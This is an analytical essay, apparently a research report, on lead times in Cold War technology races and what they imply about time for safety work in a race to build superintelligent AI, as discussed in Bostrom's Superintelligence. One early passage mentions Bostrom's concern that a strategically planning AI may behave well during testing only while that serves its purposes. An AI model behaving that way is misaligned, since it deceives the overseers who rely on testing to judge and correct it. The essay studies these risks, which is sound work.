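# Lead times in technology races and the time for AI safety in Bostrom's Superintelligence

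## The question and the terms it needs

In a technology race, the lead time is the time between the first project reaching a capability and the second reaching it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at lead times in nuclear weapons, missiles, spaceflight and cryptography to judge how far the first project to build a superintelligent AI might be ahead of its nearest rival. Such an AI would vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually every area. The lead time matters for safety because, if building such an AI safely takes longer than building it carelessly, the leading project can take the extra time only while it stays ahead.

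Suppose a project could build a superintelligent AI in twelve months if it worked as fast as possible, or in eighteen months if it also made the AI safe. A less careful rival is behind it. If the rival will finish in month twenty-one, the project can spend the six extra months on safety and still finish first. But if the rival will finish in month fifteen, taking those months lets the rival build the first superintelligence, which is arguably worse than if the project had rushed. The numbers are invented, but a real project would face the same choice, and it would probably not know which situation it was in.

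Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* while Bostrom was director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Miles Brundage reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) and judged it "by far the best work on these issues to date". He noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it, and that Musk had recently given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on strategy, where he found few concrete suggestions. He also collected doubts from other researchers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought growing complexity might one day stall AI progress. The economist Robin Hanson could see no plausible way for one project to improve its AI vastly faster than the rest of the world could. Hanson's doubt matters for lead times because a project that cannot improve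 much faster than its rivals has little lead to use for safety work. Bostrom wrote in his preface that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and he did not argue that a breakthrough was close.

### The terms

A project can be a company, a government programme or a small team. The *frontrunner*, or leader, is the project closest to building superintelligent AI, and a *follower* is any project behind it. The *lead* is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability and the next project reaching it, which is called a *lag* from the follower's side.

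A lead of a given number of months can mean a small or a large gap in ability, depending on how fast AI is improving. Two systems six months apart may be nearly equal when progress is slow, but when it is very fast, one may be at the human level and the other far above it.

Leads also shrink through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers by publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. A lead may differ from the *catch-up time*, which is how long a follower needs to draw level once the leader stops. The follower may need less time than the leader took if it can copy the leader's work, or more if it depended on a steady flow of the leader's published results.

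*Takeoff* is the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom defines it as starting when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, and ending when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. He fixes both human baselines at their 2014 level, so later gains in human intelligence would not change the endpoint.

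Bostrom defines takeoff speeds slightly differently in chapters 4 and 5. In chapter 5, where he discusses leads, a fast takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, a slow one takes many years or decades, and a medium one lies in between. In chapter 4, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three weeks is fast in chapter 5 but falls between fast and moderate in chapter 4. This report uses the chapter 5 lengths because Bostrom compares them with the historical lags.

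During the takeoff, the AI may pass the *crossover point*, when it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than all outside effort does. Before the crossover, progress comes mostly from the project's staff and from other people's work that the project can use. After it, every gain in the AI's ability adds to the effort that produces the next gain, so progress speeds up unless further improvements become harder at a matching rate. A takeoff can therefore be gradual for most of its length and very quick at the end.

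A *decisive strategic advantage* is one large enough to achieve complete world domination, which is far more than dominating a market or winning a war. Somebody also has to hold the advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that the copies of a single AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anybody such an advantage, because many different parties might control the copies.

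A project that gains a decisive strategic advantage may use it to form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or even a set of strong, self-enforcing global norms. A project could also hold the advantage without forming a singleton. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for some years after 1945 and did not use it to bring the world under one authority. Bostrom discusses the drawbacks of such an attempt but does not settle whether it could have succeeded.

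The *control problem* is Bostrom's name for the problem of making a superintelligent AI do what its makers intend. He distinguishes it from the familiar problem of getting employees to do what a sponsor wants, for which managers have standard remedies such as background checks and independent auditors. He argues that a project building a superintelligent AI cannot rely on good behaviour during testing, because a system that can plan strategically may behave well for as long as that serves its purposes. He concludes that the project must have a method of control in place before its system becomes superintelligent. Timing matters because a project that builds the system first and plans to fix it later may not get the chance.

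Finally, *safety delay* is the extra calendar time a project needs to build its AI safely rather than as fast as it can. The term is not Bostrom's. It refers to time spent waiting, which can differ greatly from the amount of work done. Ten researchers might spend three years on control methods without delaying the project, provided they finish before the engineers need the results. A two-week test that requires the whole project to stop delays it by two weeks. More money and staff can increase the amount of safety work done, but they do not always shorten the delay.

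### The argument in five steps

With these terms, the argument from lead times to safety runs as follows.

1. Past technology races suggest how large a lead the frontrunner is likely to have.
2. The speed of the takeoff decides what a lead of that size is worth.
3. Designing the AI safely costs the frontrunner extra time.
4. The lead must exceed that extra time by some margin.
5. The frontrunner must choose to spend its lead on safety.

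The comparison between lead and delay fits on one line. If L is the lead, D the safety delay and m the margin, the frontrunner can afford to be careful when

L > D + m

with all three in months. In the invented example the lead was nine months and the delay six, which leaves three months for everything the frontrunner may have got wrong. There is a good deal to get wrong. It has to estimate its own safety delay before it has done the work, and it has to estimate its lead over a rival that may be keeping its progress secret. The lead can also change during the delay, if the follower speeds up or learns from the leader.

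Takeoff speed affects this sum in two opposing ways. A fast takeoff makes even a modest lead very powerful, since the frontrunner can complete the transition before any follower begins it. But it also leaves almost no time for safety work once it has started, and Bostrom writes that humanity's fate would then depend essentially on preparations already in place. It follows, though he does not put it in these terms, that the frontrunner would have to do any waiting just before the takeoff. If it waited longer than its lead, a follower could start first and finish before anyone else began. A medium or slow takeoff might let a project pause partway and study its system, but its rivals may be partway through as well.

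The argument needs all five steps. A two-year lead does not help if the safety work takes five years, or if the frontrunner uses the two years to get further ahead. A short lead does not by itself show that there is too little time, since the delay might be even shorter.

### What Bostrom wrote and what others have to add

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six historical races between the great powers, with lags of about one month to five years, and takes a few months to a few years as typical. He then compares that range with how long a takeoff might last. He concludes that two projects would be very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several would very probably go through a slow one together. In a medium takeoff, either outcome is possible.

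In that chapter, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A longer and more secure lead makes it more likely that one project will dictate the future, which he regards with grave concern if the power lies with an AI that nobody controls. The safety argument uses the same figures for the time in which the frontrunner could slow down, but the lag between two projects' first tests of a weapon does not measure that time.

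Bostrom discusses the frontrunner's choice in chapter 14, where he describes a *race dynamic*, a situation in which a project fears being overtaken and so puts speed before safety. Because the fear is enough to create the dynamic, even a project with no competitors can be caught in one if it does not know that it is alone. The severity of the dynamic depends, among other things, on how close the race is and how many teams are in it.

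Chapter 14 also has a simple model in which each team's performance depends on its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes, and the team with the highest performance builds the first AI. This puts a team's advantage over its rivals and the penalty for precautions on the same scale, but the scale is abstract and the model gives no way to convert it into months. In discussing the model, Bostrom remarks that a leader who knows it is leading "has some margin for additional safety precautions", but he does not say how much.

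He comes closest to a comparison in calendar time a few pages earlier, in a passage on whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. He imagines a frontrunner with a six-month lead in that technology, whose first emulated people are patient and concerned with safety. If they run 100,000 times faster than biological brains, they can work on the control problem for fifty thousand years of their own time before other emulations compete with them. Bostrom does use a lead measured in months for safety work here, but he doesn't estimate how long the control problem would take, so the passage doesn't show that fifty thousand years would be enough. The example also shows why the definition of a lead has to specify calendar time. Fast emulations would do far more work in six months than human researchers would, although the rival is equally close in both cases.

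Bostrom adds that the frontrunner could use those six months to form a singleton, and its team would then have unlimited time. The frontrunner would be using its lead to stop its rivals instead of to do safety work. This would concentrate power in whoever was ahead, and it requires a decisive strategic advantage, which a six-month lead may or may not bring.

Bostrom says that safeguards can slow a project down and that projects in a close race may skimp on them. This supports the step about extra time, but in discussing historical lags and the race dynamic he doesn't estimate how many months safety would add or compare that delay with a lead in months. To complete the inequality, a reader has to combine the lags of chapter 5 with the race dynamic of chapter 14 and look to later writers for the rest. Some of those writers connect lead and safety directly. The essay *the free world must prevail*,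 from the website Situational Awareness, includes the line "Every month of lead will matter for safety too" and places the greatest risks in a tight race. The claim that more lead helps safety is easy to accept. Whether the lead is enough depends on how it compares with the delay, and Bostrom's evidence for the size of the lead is the record of the six races.

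## The six technology races in the book and how well their dates hold

The six races appear in a box of about three pages in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom chose technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, for their military use or their symbolism, and estimated how many months the second country took to follow the first. The technologies are the fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms; the fusion bomb, which joins light ones and can be far more powerful; satellite launch; human launch into space; the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM); and the multiple-warhead missile (MIRV), which can send each of its warheads to a different target.

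| Technology | Leader | Follower | Bostrom's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
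| Intercontinental missile | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom's table dates events only by year, and he gives the gaps in months separately. The months shown here are those of the events that best fit his figures.

Bostrom calls the gaps "very approximately" right, and he relies on them when he treats a lead of a few months to a few years as typical. He does not average them, and an average would be a poor guide for a frontrunner planning around its lead. Three of the gaps are four months or less and three are three years or more, so none is close to the mean of about 26 months or the median of 20.

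The gaps do not show a clear trend either. In order of the leader's date, they are 49, 36, 4, 4, 1 and 60 months, so they shrink for sixteen years, but the last is the longest.

The figures also measure different things. For the two bombs, Bostrom counts from first test to first test. For the space launches he uses successful flights, and for the two missiles he uses each country's entry into service. A test shows that a design works, while entry into service means that an armed force has the weapon and can in principle use it, which may come years later. In an endnote, Bostrom concedes that the gap is often somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how exactly one defines "equivalent" capabilities. He adds that at least two countries used radar within a couple of years of its introduction, but that exact figures in months are hard to find. He left radar out of the table, though it might have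 filled part of the hole in the middle of his list.

### Checking the dates

Two of the six gaps are easy to confirm. The United States tested the first fission bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the National Security Archive dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, which is 49 months and two weeks later. For satellites, *SAC Missile Chronology*, a US Strategic Air Command record, lists Sputnik as entering orbit on 4 October 1957 and the American Explorer I on 31 January 1958, a few days short of four months later.

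The dates for the intercontinental missile are much less clear-cut. Bostrom counts a deployed system with a range above 5,000 kilometres, and by that standard his four-month lead is right. The head of the Strategic Air Command declared the American Atlas missile operational on 9 September 1959, and a U.S. Space Force history agrees. RussianSpaceWeb lists the Soviet R-7 as officially in service from 20 January 1960, and Russia's Presidential Library, in *The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, dates a government decree on the missile to the same day.

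But it is unclear what either side could do on those dates. The Atlas was declared operational on the day of its first successful launch from its California base. According to *SAC Missile Chronology*, the first Atlas with a nuclear warhead did not go on alert until 31 October, and no complete squadron was operational until September 1960. RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the R-7 launch facilities in Plesetsk* says the first launch complex at Plesetsk, the Soviet base north of Moscow, became operational on 15 December 1959, but no missile was fired from the base until December 1965. In both countries, officials decided when to declare the weapons operational and could have done so somewhat earlier or later.

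One official source, a history note from the US military's European Command (EUCOM), puts the Soviet Union ahead. It gives 9 February 1959 as the date the R-7 became operational at Plesetsk, seven months before the Atlas. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the base, whose first launch complex was not ready until ten months after that date, so the January 1960 date has better support.

If we count flights instead, the Soviet Union really was ahead, by 15 months. The R-7's early tests failed and exposed serious defects in its construction. It first reached its target area on its fourth launch, on 21 August 1957, according to the Presidential Library. An Atlas first flew its full range on 28 November 1958, travelling over 5,500 nautical miles down the Atlantic.

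The gap depends on which American flight is counted. In December 1957 the Americans had a fully successful Atlas flight, but that version had only its booster engines and could not separate its stages. *SAC Missile Chronology* also lists a 5,000-mile flight by a prototype of the Snark on 31 October 1957. The Snark was a winged, jet-powered missile, so it was not ballistic, but it was meant to carry a warhead between continents. If any kind of intercontinental missile counts, the gap could be ten weeks. That would be a generous reading, since President Kennedy scrapped the Snark in 1961 as "obsolete and of marginal military value".

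The United States either led this race by four months or trailed by fifteen, depending on the milestone, so it is unclear who the frontrunner was, even with decades of hindsight and open archives.

For multiple-warhead missiles, the 60-month gap seems to come from subtracting 1970 from 1975. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decision to build them, gives the same two years for land-based missiles. The American date is solid, because the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center reports that the first Minuteman III, the missile in question, went on alert on 19 August 1970. The Soviet date is less certain. The historian Stephan Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the Soviet Union started to deploy such missiles in 1974, which would make the gap between 40 and 52 months. RussianSpaceWeb reports that one of the Soviet models, the MR-UR-100,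 was in tests until 1975 and entered service afterwards. The two accounts may describe different missiles or different stages of deployment.

Measured by tests, the Soviet lag is still about five years. The Minuteman III first flew on 16 August 1968, and the Air Force Materiel Command describes that flight as the first by an American intercontinental missile able to carry multiple independent warheads. In the summer of 1973, Time reported an announcement by the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the Soviet Union had successfully tested its own "in recent weeks". *The Origin of MIRV* dates the American and Soviet submarine versions to 1971 and 1978, a gap of about seven years, so the lag was not short by any reasonable definition.

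For the remaining two races, the fusion bomb and human spaceflight, the dates are well known and the only question is which ones to use. Bostrom's table lists 1953 for the Soviet fusion bomb, but his 36-month gap runs to 1955. He explains the difference in an endnote. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that involved fusion reactions in August 1953, but he regards the one it tested in November 1955 as its first "true" fusion bomb, because most of its power came from fusion. Counting the 1953 test would cut the gap to about nine months.

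I think 1955, Bostrom's choice, is the better date for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The American device of 1952 and the Soviet bomb of 1955 both used a fission explosion to set off a separate charge of fusion fuel, whereas the 1953 Soviet bomb had a different and more limited design. If the 1953 test counts, the American test of May 1951 should count too, because it also produced fusion reactions. The gap would then be about 27 months.

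In human spaceflight, Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961 and Alan Shepard 23 days later, on 5 May. But Gagarin orbited the Earth, while Shepard made a fifteen-minute suborbital flight. The first American in orbit was John Glenn, on 20 February 1962, so the lag was ten months if the capability is putting a person into orbit.

The people in these races knew the gaps much less well than historians do. The National Security Archive notes that American intelligence analysts did not expect a Soviet atomic test as early as 1949. Kieninger finds that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger also misjudged the speed of the Soviet multiple-warhead programme. In June 1972 Kissinger told a Senate committee that the American lead in warheads would last through a five-year arms agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of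 Detente*, the United States had thought the Soviets were five years away from the technology. Even after the Soviet tests, Schlesinger did not expect the Soviets to finish developing it before 1976, but they deployed it a year or two before that.

In both cases the leader thought it had more time than it did. A frontrunner that plans its safety work around its own estimate of its lead could make the same mistake. Countries can also overestimate a rival's lead, as in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed in a large Soviet lead in deployed missiles that did not exist.

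### How far the averages move

Three of the six gaps change substantially under another plausible definition.

| Technology | Bostrom's milestone | Gap | Other milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion bomb | First "true" fusion bomb | 36 months | Soviet test of 1953 | 9 months |
| Human spaceflight | First person in space | 1 month | First person in orbit | 10 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Entry into service | 4 months, United States ahead | First full-range flight | 15 months, Soviet Union ahead |

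With all three changes, the gaps become 4, 9, 10, 15, 49 and 60 months. The median falls from 20 to about 12, but the mean falls only from about 26 to about 24. The empty range in the middle of the list partly fills, but a new one appears between 15 and 49 months.

Two of the changes lengthen a gap, and only the fusion bomb change shortens one. Changing only the fusion figure lowers the median to 6.5 months, and changing only the missile figure raises it to 25.5. These are the lowest and highest medians across all eight combinations of the three choices, and the mean ranges from 21 to 29 months. The fusion bomb affects the median so much because it is the shortest of the three long gaps. Shortening it leaves four of the six gaps short. If we instead use the 27-month fusion figure, which comes from relaxing the standard for both countries, and keep the other two changes, the median returns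 to 21 months.

The fall to 12 months therefore shows how little we can conclude from a median of six numbers, and is not a correction of Bostrom's result. His broader claim still holds, because all the alternative gaps are between a few weeks and several years. That is enough for his purpose of comparing the lags with takeoffs lasting anywhere from hours to decades.

Whether a lead is long enough to cover the safety delay can depend on which events we count. Suppose that making an AI safe takes an extra ten months. A lead of 25 months covers that comfortably, a lead of 12 barely covers it, and a lead of six and a half does not. All three numbers are close to medians of the same six races, and they differ only because of the choice of events.

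### Older inventions and the evidence from computing

The box begins with Bostrom's argument that knowledge has spread around the globe faster and faster over the long run, narrowing the gaps between technology leaders and their nearest followers. His main example is silk. China may have produced it from around 3000 BC and made it a capital crime to reveal the technique. Japan acquired the craft only around AD 300, and Byzantium in 522. The Romans, who paid high prices for silk cloth, never learned to make it.

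Taken at face value, the dates give a lag of about 3,300 years between China and Japan, but the starting date is uncertain. Bostrom's endnotes mention a genetic study that dates the domestication of the silkworm to about 4,100 years ago, which would shorten the lag to about 2,400 years. He also warns that the story that Japan got the secret when an expedition seized silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls may be too good to be true.

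Porcelain making took more than a thousand years to spread from China to Europe. Chinese potters made porcelain by about AD 600, perhaps as early as 200, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. The length of this lag again depends on the definition, because earlier American cultures had wheels but put them on toys rather than vehicles, probably because they lacked good draft animals. Bostrom adds that the Agricultural Revolution took thousands of years to spread and the Industrial Revolution hundreds, while the video game *Dance Dance Revolution* spread from Japan to Europe and North America in one year.

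The general trend is hard to deny, but we can learn little from these cases about how long a lead lasts when a rival is trying to end it. The Romans had no programme to catch up with Chinese silk makers, and the peoples of the Americas did not know that anyone was ahead of them in wheeled transport. The Cold War lags are shorter partly because ideas travelled faster and partly because two governments were spending heavily on the same goals. We can't separate these two effects using the old cases, so we can't conclude from the trend that the lags in the next race will be shorter still.

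The most relevant evidence for AI should come from computing, but there is very little of it. The book has no race for computer hardware. Bostrom observes in the endnotes that only a few firms develop each new generation of graphics chips, but he gives no lags between those firms. He suggests that mathematical inventions may be more like AI than bombs and rockets are, because they do not need new physical infrastructure. Mathematicians usually publish their discoveries, which makes them available to everyone, but they sometimes delay when a discovery has strategic value.

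Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Academic researchers discovered two of its central ideas, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the RSA encryption scheme, in 1976 and 1978. It later emerged that cryptographers at the communications security group of Britain's signals intelligence agency had known both since the early 1970s. Without exact dates for the British work, we can only say that the academics were several years behind.

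So a lead in pure mathematics can last about as long as one in nuclear weapons. But this race was unusual, because the academics did not know they were behind and were not trying to catch up with anyone. An outside observer at the time would have concluded that the academics were first, so a list of lags based on public dates will miss leaders of this kind unless they later reveal themselves. This is also a single case, or at most two closely related ones, from a field in which secrecy was part of the job.

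Bostrom suggests that large software projects might be a better comparison, but he gives no figures for them, though these are the figures a reader interested in AI would most like to have. Developers usually release software in instalments, and competing products often do different things, so it is hard to say when one has caught up with another. In her notes for the reading group, Katja Grace suggested further research into how large the gaps between modern software projects are and what determines them.

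Bostrom argues that globalisation and better surveillance may shorten the lags between projects, but that the average lag probably has a lower limit unless projects deliberately coordinate. Some projects will happen to have better staff or ideas. And if two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can closely monitor the leader.

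A reading group participant who writes as Larks doubted this, asking why a project that can see another's code couldn't run it straight away. Another participant pointed out that Bostrom had not mentioned access to code, and Larks accepted that Bostrom may have had looser monitoring in mind. Daniel Filan later added, in the discussion under Grace's notes, that a follower might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the leader's code might suit only the leader's computers. These are reasons to expect some delay, but they don't show that it has to be many months. A follower with the code and the right machines might need much less time.

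### What six Cold War races can represent

The United States and the Soviet Union take the first two places in every row of the table. Bostrom's full version has columns for eight more states, and their lags are often far longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, only three years after the Soviet Union, but China, the third country to launch a person into space, did so only in 2003, 42 years after the first two. Britain's entry for intercontinental missiles, 1968, refers to Polaris missiles that it bought from the United States. It makes sense to use the gap between first and second, because a frontrunner cares most about its nearest rival. But the size of that gap reflects an unusual situation in which two superpowers were willing to spend enormous sums to match each other.

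The six races were not independent. The Soviet Union designed the R-7 as a weapon, and the same rocket launched its first two satellites, as the Presidential Library notes. A modified R-7 later carried Gagarin. The satellite, the intercontinental missile and human spaceflight therefore came from one contest in rocketry, and they account for the three short gaps in the list. The split between short and long lags could mean that technologies come in two kinds, or equally that one close race appears three times.

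Grace asked the reading group how useful bombs and space projects are for picturing what will happen with AI. One participant, diegocaleiro, replied that space projects are more like a peacock's tail, a showy display, whereas bombs are like the ability to poison. He thought AI was powerful in the way weapons are, so the comparison with military technology should get more weight.

If we follow his advice and leave out the satellite and the human flight, Bostrom's remaining gaps are 49, 36, 4 and 60 months, with a mean of 37 and a median of 42.5. The median more than doubles, and the frontrunner appears to have a lead of three and a half years. I would not put much weight on this, because weapons and displays are hard to separate when the same rocket serves as both. Still, anyone who thinks the prestige projects are irrelevant to AI should expect longer leads than Bostrom's full list suggests.

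The list also includes only races that had a second finisher. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union never did. That contest had at least as much symbolic significance as the first human spaceflight, but it has no lag to record. Leaving out such cases makes followers look faster than they are. Adding the Moon landing as a seventh race with a very long gap raises the median of Bostrom's figures from 20 to 36 months. Adding radar, with a gap of two years or less, would lower it again. With so few cases, each decision about which races to include can change the median by a year or more.

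A larger sample would help a great deal. Ideally, someone would choose a few hundred technologies without knowing the lags, fix a milestone for each, and record when the first and second inventor or state reached it, including the cases where nobody came second. Bostrom does not use such a sample. He points to an extensive literature on patent races and arms races, but says that reviewing it is beyond the scope of his investigation. He offers his six examples only to give "a sense of the distribution", so readers should not treat them as a survey.

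None of the six leaders was a private company, and the lags between companies could be quite different from those between hostile states. The Cold War powers had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons from each other, whereas a company earns money by letting other people use its products. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or perhaps only within one country or coalition during a war. He wrote that a small group with a valuable invention will normally sell or lease it, because it is more useful when more people use it.

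A sample of state programmes might still be more appropriate than it first seems, because Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a takeoff. If he is right, the end of the race might look more like the Manhattan Project than a contest between software companies. But this depends on governments foreseeing the takeoff, and he also thinks they might miss it completely.

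Finally, the Cold War races had only two serious contestants, and the gap between the first two finishers depends partly on how many projects are competing. In an endnote, Bostrom assumes that projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Under that assumption, the first two tend to finish closer together as the number of projects grows, although he notes that the expected gap shrinks very slowly.

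He doesn't give numbers, but they are easy to work out if the projects are evenly matched and independent. If σ is the standard deviation of their finishing times, the expected gap between first and second is about 1.13σ with two projects, 0.67σ with five and 0.54σ with ten. If the 26-month mean of Bostrom's six gaps is a fair average for two contestants, the same standard deviation would give an average lead of about 15 months with five and about 12 with ten.

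Real projects are neither evenly matched nor independent. A project with far more money or talent than the rest could be well ahead however many others there are, and projects that learn from each other would finish closer together than the model predicts. Bostrom believes any one technological goal rarely has more than a handful of serious competitors. Even within that range, going from two competitors to five shortens the expected lead by almost a year, which is more than most of the disputes about dates would change it.

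## Why followers caught up when they did

A follower that finishes four years late may have worked slowly, or it may have started four years late and worked as fast as the leader. The late starter is the more dangerous rival because it can match the leader's pace. To judge the value of its lead, a frontrunner has to know what caused it. The Soviet atomic bomb is a good case for separating these causes because historians can now compare records from both sides.

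### A late start and scarce uranium

In October 1941 President Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to go ahead and explore an atomic bomb. The first American test came 45 months later. The Soviet Union set up a small research project in September 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway says that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, struggled to recruit anyone in a country at war. Holloway estimates that the project had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test came 48 months later.

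The two countries took almost the same time to finish after these decisions. The United States decided 46 months earlier and finished 49 months earlier, so the difference in starting dates could account for nearly the whole lag. The comparison is rough, since the full American effort began only in 1942 and Soviet scientists had done almost three years of laboratory work before Stalin's decision. But it suggests that the American lead was weak evidence of how fast the Soviet Union could move once it tried.

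The Soviet Union also needed more workers to keep that pace. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on its nuclear programme in some way, including some 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Bostrom says the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The Americans had uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, while in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get theirs.

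General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet occupation, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But Soviet scientists found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Holloway writes that uranium turned up in other geological conditions once finding it became a priority. Groves made the Soviet bomb more expensive and may have delayed it, but he could not prevent it.

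### What the spies saved

Soviet intelligence probably first learned of atomic bomb projects from Britain, according to another interview in the Nuclear Museum collection. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The Soviets did nothing with the report for about a year. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw the report in late 1942 and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

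The most valuable material came later from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. He supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which complicates the design. The Soviet physicists could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. They copied the American design for their first bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that Oscar Seborer had also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

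Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are rough. The Federation of American Scientists cites some estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. Holloway believed the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to a profile of his work by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

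An American forecast offers a rough check on the two-year figure. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that another country would need five years to build a bomb, or until about 1951. The estimate was based on a country's incentives, scientific talent, technological ability, starting point and access to uranium. Adding two years to the actual Soviet date of August 1949 gives August 1951, so the forecast may have been about right for a Soviet Union without spies, although one match could easily be luck. Other experts were much further off. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the American project, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

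Spying saved only limited time because the design was only part of the work. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, but the first plutonium production reactor had to close for a year, and stolen designs could not make up for the lost production. Secrecy also made the intelligence harder to use. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York profile, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them repeat the work independently.

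### Knowing that it works

By the summer of 1945 Stalin had good intelligence about the American bomb. Soviet agents had predicted the date of the July plutonium test to within a few days. Yet he did not make the bomb his top priority until after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. Holloway has seen no evidence that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and believes the attack came as a shock to him.

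Bostrom notes that demonstrating an invention can encourage others to develop it independently, and that fear of falling behind can spur them to catch up. In the Soviet case, fear seems to have mattered more. Kurchatov had known since 1942 that a bomb was feasible, but he could not get the staff and materials until his government was frightened.

The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course, except that the Americans had nothing to demonstrate yet. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, but Beria was preoccupied with the fission bomb and ignored them. On 1 February 1950 newspapers reported President Truman's announcement that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and Stalin signed two decrees for a Soviet one before the month was over. The American test of November 1952 had little effect, because the Soviet leaders did not know how powerful it was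 and were not sure that it had involved fusion.

A frontrunner can therefore shorten its own lead by announcing what it intends to build. This is a problem for a company that needs customers and investors, because it has to impress them in public, where its rivals can also watch.

### Published research

In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material that a nuclear chain reaction needs. He had wondered whether to publish it. He and Otto Frisch then used the method to show that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons, and this secret result started the British programme. But two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had read the published paper, and in 1941 they used it to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms before the German invasion interrupted their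 work.

Peierls and Frisch kept their conclusion secret, but other good physicists could reach a similar one from the method alone. A developer that publishes its methods and withholds only the final product may reveal more than it expects.

A frontrunner that has always published may also alert its rivals if it stops publishing to avoid helping them. A review of Holloway's book, *Stalin and the Bomb*, mentions that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American articles on nuclear topics had suddenly disappeared. He took this as a sign that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and urged his government to start a programme.

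### Switching to a better design

The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a test case for Bostrom's point that a rival may need many months to switch approaches, although Soviet physicists could see little of what the United States was doing.

In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an account of the hydrogen bomb design that the Americans were considering. The Soviet government set up two groups and showed the account to only one of them. The other group included Andrei Sakharov, who came up with a design that alternated layers of fission and fusion fuel, apparently without help from spies. The Soviet Union tested this "layer cake" in August 1953. It worked, but unlike the newer American design, its explosive power could not be increased without limit.

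American tests in the spring of 1954 showed the Soviet physicists that their rivals had a much better design. Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris, which confirmed that the explosions involved fusion, but Holloway says the physicists did not get the design from it. They found an equivalent one themselves and tested it in November 1955, about twenty months after the American tests. Shortly before the Soviet test, Kurchatov and others had written to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought it probable.

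Bostrom's argument concerns only the time needed to switch to a better approach, but these physicists' twenty months also included inventing it. A rival that could see the American design would presumably have needed less time, though it would still have had to build and test a new device.

### When a follower falls too far behind

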